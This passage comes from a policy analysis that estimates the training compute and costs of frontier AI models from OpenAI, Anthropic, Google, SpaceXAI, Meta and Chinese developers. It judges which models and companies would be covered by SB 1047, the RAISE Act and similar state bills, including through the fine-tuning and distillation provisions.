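Llama 4 Behemoth is easier to judge because Epoch AI could use the number of parameters and the size of the dataset to estimate its training compute at 5.2×10^25 operations, about half the 10^26 threshold. The estimate is preliminary because Meta was still training the model when Epoch AI made it in mid-2025. Meta would have had to nearly double the training data to reach the threshold. At $1.90 to $2.10 per H100-hour, the range for one-year contracts at the end of 2024, a BF16 run would have cost $69 million to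 $77 million.

### Chinese and other open-weight models

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can count the parameters. Stanford HAI reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 560 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 operations.

The best-known Chinese models of 2025 fall far below the compute threshold. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion active parameters and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 about 30 billion, and each was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives 3.3×10^24 and 2.7×10^24 operations, about 3 percent of the threshold. DeepSeek-R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, cost $5.6 million to train. Reinforcement learning might have doubled the chip-hours, but the total would still be around $11 million.

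When Epoch AI searched Chinese leaderboards for large models in mid-2025, the highest figure it found was 3.6×10^25 operations, for Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus from 2024. Huawei's Pangu Ultra used 1.1×10^25. The list of models above 10^25 included no DeepSeek or Alibaba Qwen models, although Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models from various developers were also above that level. Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024, used 7.9×10^24.

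Spending figures support the same conclusion for Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and its competitor MiniMax. According to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, Z.ai spent about $180 million on computing for research and development in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent about $140 million in the first three quarters. Either total could in theory have paid for one $100 million run, but by Denain and Wu's figures, final runs accounted for only 12.3 percent of such spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. That comes to about $22 million for all of Z.ai's final runs and $32 million for all of MiniMax's.

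Open-weight models from elsewhere fall short of the threshold by similar margins. The American model Trinity Large used about 1.3×10^24 operations. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks, but it has so few parameters that it would need more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

The Chinese models of 2026 probably fail the joint test, but this is less certain because a single large run could change the result. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer that started from DeepSeek-V3's level at the end of 2024 and kept to that pace would reach 10^26 operations in early 2027. Chinese developers may now have enough chips to get there sooner. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus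 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest. If Colossus 2 has at least the capacity of the previous record holder, about 700,000 H100s, the Horinger site could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months.

### Company spending and the cost of one model

To judge the flagship models of 2026, an analyst has to rely more on information about their developers. The figure that is easiest to find, total spending, is also the one most easily misread.

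News reports based on investor documents put OpenAI's 2024 costs at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and so counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024, bringing research and training to $5 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures are partly projections. Because OpenAI rented nearly all of its computing, these amounts are closer to the cloud prices used in the bills than a budget for buying hardware would be.

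GPT-4.5 was probably the largest model OpenAI trained that year, and its middle cost estimate of $390 million is 8 percent of the $5 billion. Using the $3 billion training budget as the cost of GPT-4.5 would overstate it almost eightfold. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and other releases, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Sora Turbo and the first reasoning models. It is also unclear how OpenAI separates training from research.

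The same figures can give a rough budget for final runs. The next table does this for OpenAI and Anthropic, using Denain and Wu's range of 9.6 to 22.6 percent for the share spent on such runs. Anthropic's $4.1 billion comes from Epoch AI, which relied on news reports of the company's projections. The numbers of notable models come from Stanford HAI.

| Company in 2025 | Research and training compute | Implied budget for final runs | Notable models | Average per model |
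|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $9 billion | $860 million to $2.0 billion | 19 | $45 million to $107 million |
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $390 million to $930 million | 7 | $56 million to $132 million |

The averages are close to $100 million, but developers divide their budgets unevenly. Anthropic's largest model of the year could have cost well over $100 million while its smallest cost a few million. Opus 4 may therefore meet a dollar-only test, but the averages are not enough to confirm it.

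### Data centers and computing capacity

A training run of 10^26 operations takes only a small part of the computing power the major developers now have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five best-equipped developers were using in December 2025, in H100 equivalents. Completing 10^26 operations in 90 days requires about 32,500 H100s running in BF16 at 40 percent utilization.

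| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Share needed for 10^26 operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 1.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 2.1% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 2.7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 3.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 5.3% |

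All five could therefore have trained such a model without much difficulty, but that doesn't show that they did. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, yet GPT-5, the flagship model it released that August, used less training compute than its predecessor. About half of OpenAI's computing that year went to inference, and much of the other half went to experiments.

The size of a single site can also mislead because a site may serve several purposes or even several companies. Amazon's New Carlisle data center, which serves Anthropic, has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. If the whole site trained one model, it could perform 10^26 operations in a little over four days. SpaceX rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so the size of its data centers is weak evidence of the size of Grok.

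### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for its 2026 share offering, gave outsiders their best look yet at the company's finances. Three published totals for its compute commitments range from $441 billion in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) to roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), with a figure in between from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The totals probably cover different contracts or periods. The commitments are for future computing, much of which will serve customers, so they cannot be used to estimate the cost of a model that already exists.

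Figures for past spending are more useful. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At those rates, $100 million would have paid for nearly three months of that spending in 2023 but less than a day of it in the third quarter of 2026.

R&D World put Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, more than twice what the company spent on research and training compute in all of 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because research and development budgets normally include salaries. But even if compute made up only half of the $9.74 billion, and final training runs took only 9.6 percent of that half, Anthropic would have spent about $470 million on final runs in six months. It would have had to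 divide that sum among at least five runs of similar size to keep every model under $100 million.

### The flagship models of 2026

That arithmetic is one reason to classify Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and the Fable models as probably covered. Another is Anthropic's 2025 statement that its future models would be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimated compute was about a third of 10^26. The price of Mythos Preview also suggests a larger model, since larger models cost more to run. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for it, compared with $5 for Opus 4.6. But a company that is short of chips can also charge more for a model that no competitor matches.

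Some of these models may share a training run, so the cost of that run may determine whether several of them meet a definition. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic applies the results of some safety tests to Fable 5, which suggests that the two models share most of their training.

The best evidence on OpenAI's GPT-6 family is a September 2025 forecast by Epoch AI, which predicted that OpenAI would use far more compute to train GPT-6 than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI reasoned that post-training compute could not keep growing so quickly without becoming a large part of the total. It acknowledged that shortages of good training data or reinforcement learning tasks could limit the increase. The forecast supports counting GPT-6 as meeting the compute condition only if GPT-4.5 met it, and both judgments are uncertain.

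OpenAI's budget strengthens the case. The company committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If half went to research and training, as in 2025, and 9.6 percent of that went to final runs, those runs would cost $2.4 billion. OpenAI could keep every model under $100 million only by splitting that money among two dozen or more. GPT-6 and its successors up to GPT-6.2 therefore probably pass both tests, if the cost of each includes the pretraining it builds on. The models between GPT-5 and GPT-6 are harder to place. Sam Altman told staff in March 2026 that OpenAI had finished pretraining a new model, code-named Spud, which confirms a new run but not its size.

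High scores add little evidence that a model cost $100 million to train. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute, so Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could lead Epoch AI's index of model capabilities without having used the most compute.

Gemini 4 is probably covered. It would miss the compute threshold only if Google trained it with less than twice the estimated compute of Gemini Ultra, which came nearly three years earlier. Google had access to far more hardware by the time of Gemini 4. Shipments of its chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone were equivalent to about 2 million H100s, although some of those chips went to other uses.

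The main reason to think SpaceXAI's newer models exceed 10^26 operations is the scale of its earlier training. Grok 4.5 or a later model would have to use less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute to fall below that threshold. Elon Musk wrote in April 2026 that seven models were in training at Colossus 2, some of them with 6 trillion or 10 trillion parameters. Those totals are not enough to calculate training compute, which depends on active parameters and training tokens. A 10-trillion-parameter model would take 1.5×10^26 operations with 5 percent of its parameters active and 50 trillion training tokens, but 3.6×10^25 with 2 percent active and 30 trillion tokens.

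As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Newer models could nonetheless meet the legal threshold of 10^26 operations. A model could have used four times that many and still rank behind Grok 4, and the list would omit a larger run whose details remain secret.

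## Classifying fine-tuned and distilled models

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed in 2025 could both cover a model that cost far less than $100 million if its developer built it from a model that already qualified. SB 1047 applies this rule to fine-tuned models, with thresholds of 3×10^25 operations and $10 million, and the RAISE Act applies it to distilled models, with a threshold of $5 million. No model is certain to qualify under either rule. GPT-5 and Google's recent Flash models are the most likely to, but this depends on facts the companies have not disclosed.

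### Reinforcement learning as fine-tuning

The main candidates under SB 1047 are reasoning models, which developers make by applying reinforcement learning to a base model. The bill text in AGORA defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained covered model "by exposing it to additional data." Reinforcement learning appears to fit this definition, since the developer gives the model new problems and trains it on its own scored answers. A developer could object that reinforcement learning right after pretraining is the last stage of the initial training. The operations used in reinforcement learning would then count toward the main threshold of 10^26 instead.

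If a developer applies exactly 3×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to a covered base model, using H100s rented at $2 an hour, the cost depends heavily on utilization. Denain and Wu put utilization for reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix.

| Format and utilization | H100-hours | Cost at $2 per hour | Hourly price at which the cost is $10 million |
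|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, 40% | 10.5 million | $21 million | $0.95 |
| BF16, 40% | 21 million | $42 million | $0.47 |
| BF16, 20% | 42 million | $84 million | $0.24 |
| BF16, 10% | 84 million | $169 million | $0.12 |
| BF16, 5% | 169 million | $337 million | $0.06 |

The $10 million condition therefore excludes no additional models. Even at the chips' full BF16 speed and $1.38 an hour, the cheapest marketplace rate in July 2026, the run would cost $11.6 million. The condition would exclude a run of this size only if 10^18 operations cost less than about $0.33, a third of the estimated rate for Grok 4. At 10 percent utilization and $2 an hour, $10 million would buy only 1.8×10^24 operations, 6 percent of what the route requires.

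SB 1047 also placed duties on "covered model derivatives," which include copies of covered models fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million is neither a covered model nor a derivative, although an unmodified copy is a derivative. A court might have tried to avoid that result.

### Which reasoning models would qualify?

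With a larger base model, reinforcement learning can reach 3×10^25 operations while using a smaller share of the total computing. If reinforcement learning made up 20 percent of the total, which is the estimated share of post-training for DeepSeek-R1, the base model would need 1.2×10^26 operations. If it made up 5 percent, the base model would need 5.7×10^26, more than the largest known training run.

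That share may rise as budgets grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the most efficient share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 percent to 32 percent as the budget increased. At 32 percent, any base model above 10^26 operations would be large enough. But commercial models are more than a thousand times bigger than the 20-million-parameter model. For the larger models tested, extra reinforcement learning barely changed the chance of at least one right answer in 16 tries, and extra pretraining sometimes raised it more.

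Grok 4 is the best-documented test case. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok-3. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 from its estimate for Grok 4 leaves 4×10^25 operations, just over the fine-tuning threshold. This is weak evidence, because lowering the Grok 4 estimate by slightly more than 2 percent would put the difference under the threshold.

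Chip-hours give another rough check. If half of the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 went to reinforcement learning in BF16, that stage passed 3×10^25 operations at any utilization above about 7 percent. Both of Denain and Wu's ranges include 7 percent, so the stage may or may not have passed that figure.

Grok 4 meets SB 1047's main definition if its pretraining counts. The fine-tuning route would matter only on a narrow reading that treats Grok 4 as a fine-tuned Grok-3 and counts the earlier pretraining toward Grok-3 alone. That reading has some merit, because if a fine-tuned model inherited all the operations and costs of its base, every fine-tuned version of a covered model would meet the main definition, and the separate thresholds for fine-tuned models would be pointless.

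OpenAI's first reasoning models fail the earlier requirement that the base model be covered, if OpenAI built them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, as Epoch AI presumes. Neither was a covered model. GPT-5 also fails this requirement if the smaller model OpenAI built it on was not covered, however much reinforcement learning OpenAI added.

SB 1047 also counts a company as a developer if it fine-tunes someone else's covered model above the thresholds. The company would need access to the model's weights, and the open-weight models with known training compute were all trained with well under 10^26 operations. For now, the fine-tuning provision applies mainly to companies that already have a covered model of their own.

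### What counts as distillation under the RAISE Act

SB 1047 has no provision for distilled models. A distilled model has its own weights, so training it does not adjust the weights of a covered model. The RAISE Act has a provision for distilled models but no separate one for fine-tuned models.

The passed text from the New York State Senate defines knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities." Supervised learning means training on examples with a target answer. Training a smaller model to copy a larger model's answers therefore qualifies, but using the larger model only to grade answers during reinforcement learning probably does not. The act does not specify whether "larger" refers to total or active parameters.

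A model can qualify through distillation only if its source model meets both main conditions. This also applies when the source is itself a distilled model.

At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization in BF16, the threshold amount of $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours, or about 3.6×10^24 operations. That is enough to train a model with 20 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens.

It is unclear whether the cost includes running the larger model. In one common form of distillation, the larger model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer trains the smaller model to match those probabilities. Training usually takes about six operations per token for each of the smaller model's active parameters. If the larger model has ten times as many active parameters, scoring each token adds about 20 more. Including these would raise the cost of a $2 million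 run to about $8.7 million at equal utilization. The act counts computing "used in the final training run," which arguably includes scoring during the run but not answers that a developer generated months earlier.

### Gemini Flash and other candidates

Google has documented its use of distillation better than most developers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google used distillation for the Gemini 2.5 models of Flash size and below, as it had for the Gemini 1.5 series. The source models are harder to identify. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, said in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that Google can distill Flash models from its Pro models but also has internal models it may never release. An unreleased source model could have been trained with more than 10^26 operations even if the matching Pro model was not.

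Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Flash as based on Gemini 3 Pro but doesn't call the method distillation. It also says Flash is less capable than Pro, which Google DeepMind gives as a reason to rely on Pro's safety results. But 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3 Flash with Pro-level performance, rolling out now* (2025) reported that Flash was comparable to Pro and beat it on some benchmarks. Flash probably meets the act's requirement of "similar" capabilities, since they don't have to be identical. It is much less certain whether Gemini 3 Pro itself meets the main definition.

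Google's customers can also distill models through Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*, which lets them train Gemini 2.5 Flash on the answers and reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If only the customer's own run counts, that run would have to use the equivalent of more than 2.5 million H100-hours, at $2 per hour, to exceed $5 million. Adapting a model to a company's own tasks is likely to need far less.

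No model that Meta distilled from Llama 4 Behemoth meets the definition, because Behemoth used only about half of the required 10^26 operations. A small Claude model distilled from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fail for the same reason, while the status of one distilled from Opus 4 would be as uncertain as that of Opus 4. If Amodei's denial is accurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not distilled from a larger model.

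This route could matter most for GPT-5. GPT-4.5 probably qualifies as a frontier model, and GPT-5 very likely cost more than $5 million. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on answers from GPT-4.5, GPT-5 would then be a frontier model even if it used far fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI had the opportunity to do this, but that is not evidence that it did.

| Model | Possible source | Does the source qualify? | Cost over $5 million? | Distillation route |
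|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro or an internal model | Probably not | Unknown | Probably not |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro or an internal model | Borderline or unknown | Unknown | Undetermined |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro or an internal model | Borderline or unknown | Unknown | Undetermined |
| Llama 4 models distilled from Behemoth | Llama 4 Behemoth | No | Irrelevant | No |
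| GPT-5 | GPT-4.5, if OpenAI used its outputs | Probably | Very likely | Possible |

### Training on a competitor's outputs

The RAISE Act does not require the two models to belong to the same company. This matters because Anthropic has alleged that MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI extracted answers from Claude to train their own models. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than to either of the others. Anthropic is a competitor of these companies, and the number of exchanges is not evidence of how MiniMax used them.

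To classify a MiniMax model as distilled, someone would have to show:

- which Claude model produced the answers, and that it met both main conditions;
- that MiniMax used the answers as targets in supervised training;
- that the resulting model was smaller than the Claude model and had similar capabilities;
- that its compute cost exceeded $5 million.

The claim may fail on the first point alone. The allegation dates from March 2026 or earlier. Of the Claude models released by then, 3.7 Sonnet does not meet the main definition, Sonnet 4 probably does not, and Opus 4 is borderline. Proving that a model is smaller than Claude would also be hard without Anthropic's parameter counts.

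The cost depends on whether the whole training run counts or only the part that used Claude's answers. If the 13 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each, a generous assumption, they contained 130 billion tokens. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek-R1, on those tokens would take about 2.9×10^22 operations and cost roughly $40,000 at $1.40 per 10^18 operations. If the entire final run counts, DeepSeek-V3, at $5.6 million, would just pass the threshold. The act's definition refers to the model's final training run, which favors counting all of it.

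Even then, MiniMax would probably not have been a large developer. It spent $141 million on research computing over a year. Denain and Wu estimate that about 12 percent of that, or $17 million, went to final training runs for models other than its Hailuo video models. At that rate, MiniMax would need almost six years to spend more than $100 million on distilled models.

A model's behavior is poor evidence that it was distilled from another model. Andon Labs found that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this finding little weight, because Z.ai could have collected AI-generated text from the web without targeting Claude.

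### How many models is Gemini 3?

Both routes assume that one can tell a new model from a version of an earlier one. Google's Gemini 3 family shows how hard that is. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tuned version of an earlier model. Google DeepMind traces later models back to it in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) and the cards for *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

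| Model | Model card | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No earlier model |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
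| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |

The eight models in the table trace back to a single starting point. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 15 cards with version numbers from 3 to 3.8, including cards for image and audio models, and those cards name 21 separate models. So if Gemini 3 Pro met the main definition, an analyst could count between one and 21 covered models.

Under SB 1047, an update would count as a new covered model only if it took at least 3×10^25 operations of fine-tuning. The bill has no rule for adding successive updates together, so four rounds of 10^25 operations each would not produce a new covered model, even though their total exceeds the threshold.

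The results differ under the RAISE Act, where Gemini 3 Flash could count as a frontier model if Google distilled it from a qualifying Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google based on Gemini 3 Flash, would not qualify on that ground, because a distilled model cannot serve as the source. It would need a new round of distillation from a model that meets the main definition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's status depends on whether it inherits the operations and cost of Gemini 3 Pro, which the act does not address.

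California's SB 53 counts the operations used in later modifications along with those in the original training run, as Gluck explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. If a base model is above 10^26 operations, any updated version is therefore above it too. The rule doesn't specify whether the update is a second model or the same one with a higher total.

If only independent base models count, a company doesn't get more entries by numbering its updates more often. But an update can change a model considerably. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 65.3 percent on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, compared with 48.6 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash a month earlier. Google DeepMind also moved the cutoff for some of the model's knowledge from January 2025 to March 2026 and ran a new safety assessment. These changes don't show whether the update took 3×10^25 operations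 or a hundredth of that.

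## Counting the models and developers covered each year

No model released in 2023 or 2024 meets a joint test of compute and cost like SB 1047's. At least seven models released in 2025 and 2026 clearly or probably do, and they come from four developers: xAI (now SpaceXAI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A test of cost alone, like the original Illinois bill's, adds six models and a fifth developer, Meta. A test of total spending over 12 months, like Michigan's, covers at least 11 companies if spending on experiments counts.

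These totals are based on a baseline cloud price of $4 per 10^18 operations for models released in 2023 and 2024, and $1.20 for later ones. Both prices are near the middle of the ranges used to judge the individual models. At these prices, a training run costs $100 million if it uses 2.5×10^25 operations in the earlier period or 8.3×10^25 in the later one. Both figures are below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so every model that meets the compute condition also meets the cost condition.

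The count follows Epoch AI's rule that a model needs a new training run of its own. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model, for example, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The totals leave out models that might qualify only through fine-tuning or distillation.

In the table, "clearly" means no plausible error in the estimated computing would put the model or company below the threshold. "Probably" means the best estimate or the indirect evidence puts it above the threshold. Years refer to when models were released.

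| Test | Year | Models, clearly | Models, probably | Developers, clearly | Developers, probably |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test (SB 1047, RAISE Act as passed) | 2023 | 0 | 0 | None | None |
| | 2024 | 0 | 0 | None | None |
| | 2025 | 2 | 1 | xAI | OpenAI |
| | 2026 | 0 | At least 4 | None | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, SpaceXAI |
| Dollar-only test (Illinois HB 3506 as introduced) | 2023 | 0 | 1 | None | Google |
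| | 2024 | 1 | 3 | Meta | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI |
| | 2025 | 3 | 1 | OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic |
| | 2026 | 0 | At least 4 | None | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, SpaceXAI |
| 12-month total, with experiments (Michigan HB 4668, Illinois HB 3506 as amended) | 2023 | – | – | Google, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| | 2024 | – | – | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | ByteDance, DeepSeek, Mistral, Nvidia |
| | 2025 and 2026 | – | – | The same five, MiniMax, Z.ai | ByteDance, DeepSeek, Mistral, Nvidia |

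Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 are the three 2025 models that meet the joint test. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* also counted three models, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI, under California's SB 53. That law has the same operations threshold but no cost condition.

Gemini Ultra and Grok-2 pass the dollar-only test on their best estimates, but they count only as probable because Gemini Ultra would miss the threshold if it used half the estimated computing, and Grok-2 would miss it if it used 17 percent less than estimated. Llama 3.1 405B is the only clear case before 2025, because Meta published its chip-hours. The other models on the 2024 list are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

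The figure of at least four for 2026 assumes one new training run per company. None of the four companies has disclosed enough to make its model a clear case. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3×10^27 operations, far above the threshold, and names Mythos 5 as the probable example.

Several models are too uncertain to count. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 are borderline under the joint test. If all four qualified, the 2025 count would rise from three models to seven, and the number of developers from two to four. Under the dollar-only test, ByteDance's Doubao-pro comes to exactly $100 million and Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus to $144 million. The GLM-4-Plus estimate is based on benchmark scores and is hard to reconcile with the roughly $22 million that the company, now called Z.ai, appears to have spent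 on final runs in the first half of 2025.

Counting by release year also makes the joint test seem to start later than it would have. SB 1047's duties would have begun before training, and OpenAI probably started training GPT-4.5 in May 2024. If the bill had been in force then, OpenAI would probably have had a covered model that year.

### Why there are fewer developers than models

A few companies train most of the largest models. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations has 33 entries from 12 developers, and 19 of those models are from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

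The developer count also depends less on what counts as a new model. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok-3's pretraining, the two might count as one model, but xAI would still be one developer. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, a record of the highest-scoring models over time, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro between December 2025 and April 2026. These four releases could have come from as few as one large training run or as many as four.

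Some tests also keep a developer covered indefinitely, unlike Michigan's 12-month test. Under the RAISE Act as passed, xAI would have remained a large developer in 2026 because of Grok-3 and Grok 4, even if it had trained nothing since. By the end of 2026, the original Illinois bill would have covered five developers, including Meta, which would have qualified through Llama 3.1 405B alone.

### A developer with three $40 million runs

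A total-spending test can cover a company that has never trained a $100 million model. For example, a developer might train three models in one year, each with $40 million of computing, for a total of $120 million. At $1.20 per 10^18 operations, each run would take about 3.3×10^25 operations, a third of the compute threshold.

| Test | Amount that counts | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, covered model | $40 million per model, below 10^26 operations | No |
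| RAISE Act as passed, large developer | Nothing, because none of the models is a frontier model | No |
| Illinois HB 3506 as introduced | $40 million, the largest single model | No |
| Michigan HB 4668 and Illinois HB 3506 as amended | $120 million in 12 months, with at least one model above $5 million | Yes |

The RAISE Act's $100 million total covers only spending on frontier models, not all AI training, as the law firm Willkie (2025) notes. A company could run 30 training projects at $40 million each, spend $1.2 billion and still not be a large developer. This would be true even if computing became so cheap that $40 million paid for more than 10^26 operations, because each model would meet the compute condition but fail the cost condition.

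Timing matters more under the Michigan test. If the third run started a few months later, the 12-month total could fall to $80 million and the company would no longer qualify. Counting experiments could make it qualify again, since at the median factor of 2.2 from Cottier and colleagues, two $40 million runs imply $176 million of computing.

At the baseline price, Mistral Large cost $44 million and Mistral Large 2 cost $84 million. Neither model reaches $100 million alone, but their combined cost of $128 million would meet the total if Mistral trained both models within 12 months.

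The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai more easily meet definitions that include the cost of experiments, because each spent well over $100 million on research computing within 12 months. No known MiniMax model cost close to $100 million on its own.

### Companies beyond the five largest developers

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (SpaceXAI) can easily meet the $100 million test for 12-month totals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. At $2 an hour each, running them all would cost $100 million in about 20 days. By December 2025, SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet of the five, equivalent to about 615,000 H100s, which would reach that total in less than four days. Not all of that computing goes to development, but a small share of it would be enough to reach $100 million within a year.

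There is less evidence on other companies. The table gives each company's largest known run and its cost at the baseline price, except for DeepSeek, where it uses the company's own figure. All of these models fail the joint test.

| Company | Largest known run (FLOP) | Cost of that run | One model above $100 million? | $100 million in 12 months, with experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 3.6×10^25 | $144 million | Undecided | Yes |
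| ByteDance | 2.5×10^25 | $100 million | Too close to call | Probably |
| Mistral | 2.1×10^25 | $84 million | Probably not | Probably |
| Nvidia | 1.8×10^25 | $72 million | No | Probably |
| Alibaba | 7.9×10^24 | $32 million | No | Too close to call |
| DeepSeek | 3.3×10^24 | $5.6 million | No | Probably, if reports of its chips are right |
| Amazon, Microsoft | None known above 10^25 | – | No evidence | Unknown |

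The answers for ByteDance and Nvidia in the last column depend on the factor of 2.2 for experiments, which raises their totals to $220 million and $158 million. By the same method, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-2 models come to about $44 million, or $96 million with experiments, so one more sizable model would put Alibaba above $100 million. The yearly totals also assume that companies that passed the test in 2024 continued to spend at least as much.

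For its list, Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed recent releases from Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance, and searched two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models. It did not review Amazon's releases as fully, so the absence of an Amazon model is weaker evidence that none qualifies. The list dates from mid-2025, and developers may have completed larger training runs since then.

Amazon and Microsoft own much of the hardware that other companies train on. Together with Google, Meta and Oracle, they held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Renting out that hardware does not make a company the developer of its customers' models, but SB 1047 set separate duties for operators of very large clusters. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* lists among these duties checking the identity of large customers and being able to shut down their training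 runs. Amazon and Microsoft could therefore have fallen under the bill without training a covered model.

A company with little or no revenue could also qualify. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and is thought to be doing large training runs. SB 53's main duties would apply to it only if it had $500 million in annual revenue. The RAISE Act as passed had no revenue test, but it would have covered the company only if one of its models exceeded 10^26 operations, and no public estimate shows that any of them did.

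The RAISE Act also required a link to New York, so the law would not cover a Chinese developer's model available only in China, however much it cost to train.

### What supporters and opponents predicted

Supporters of both bills said only a handful of companies would be covered. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said it was aimed at the "absolute largest models" when he announced the $100 million condition, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The promotional website *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said the bill would affect only "an extremely small set of AI developers" and no model then in existence. Both predictions hold up, since no model passed the joint test in 2024 and four developers clearly or probably had a model that did by the end of 2026.

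Supporters were less accurate about cost. Mowshowitz thought that at most one or two existing models had cost more than $100 million. At the baseline price, as many as five had done so by the end of August 2024: Gemini Ultra, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-2. None met the operations threshold, so the bill did not cover them. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) described the bill's two conditions as alternatives. If that were correct, the bill would have covered all five.

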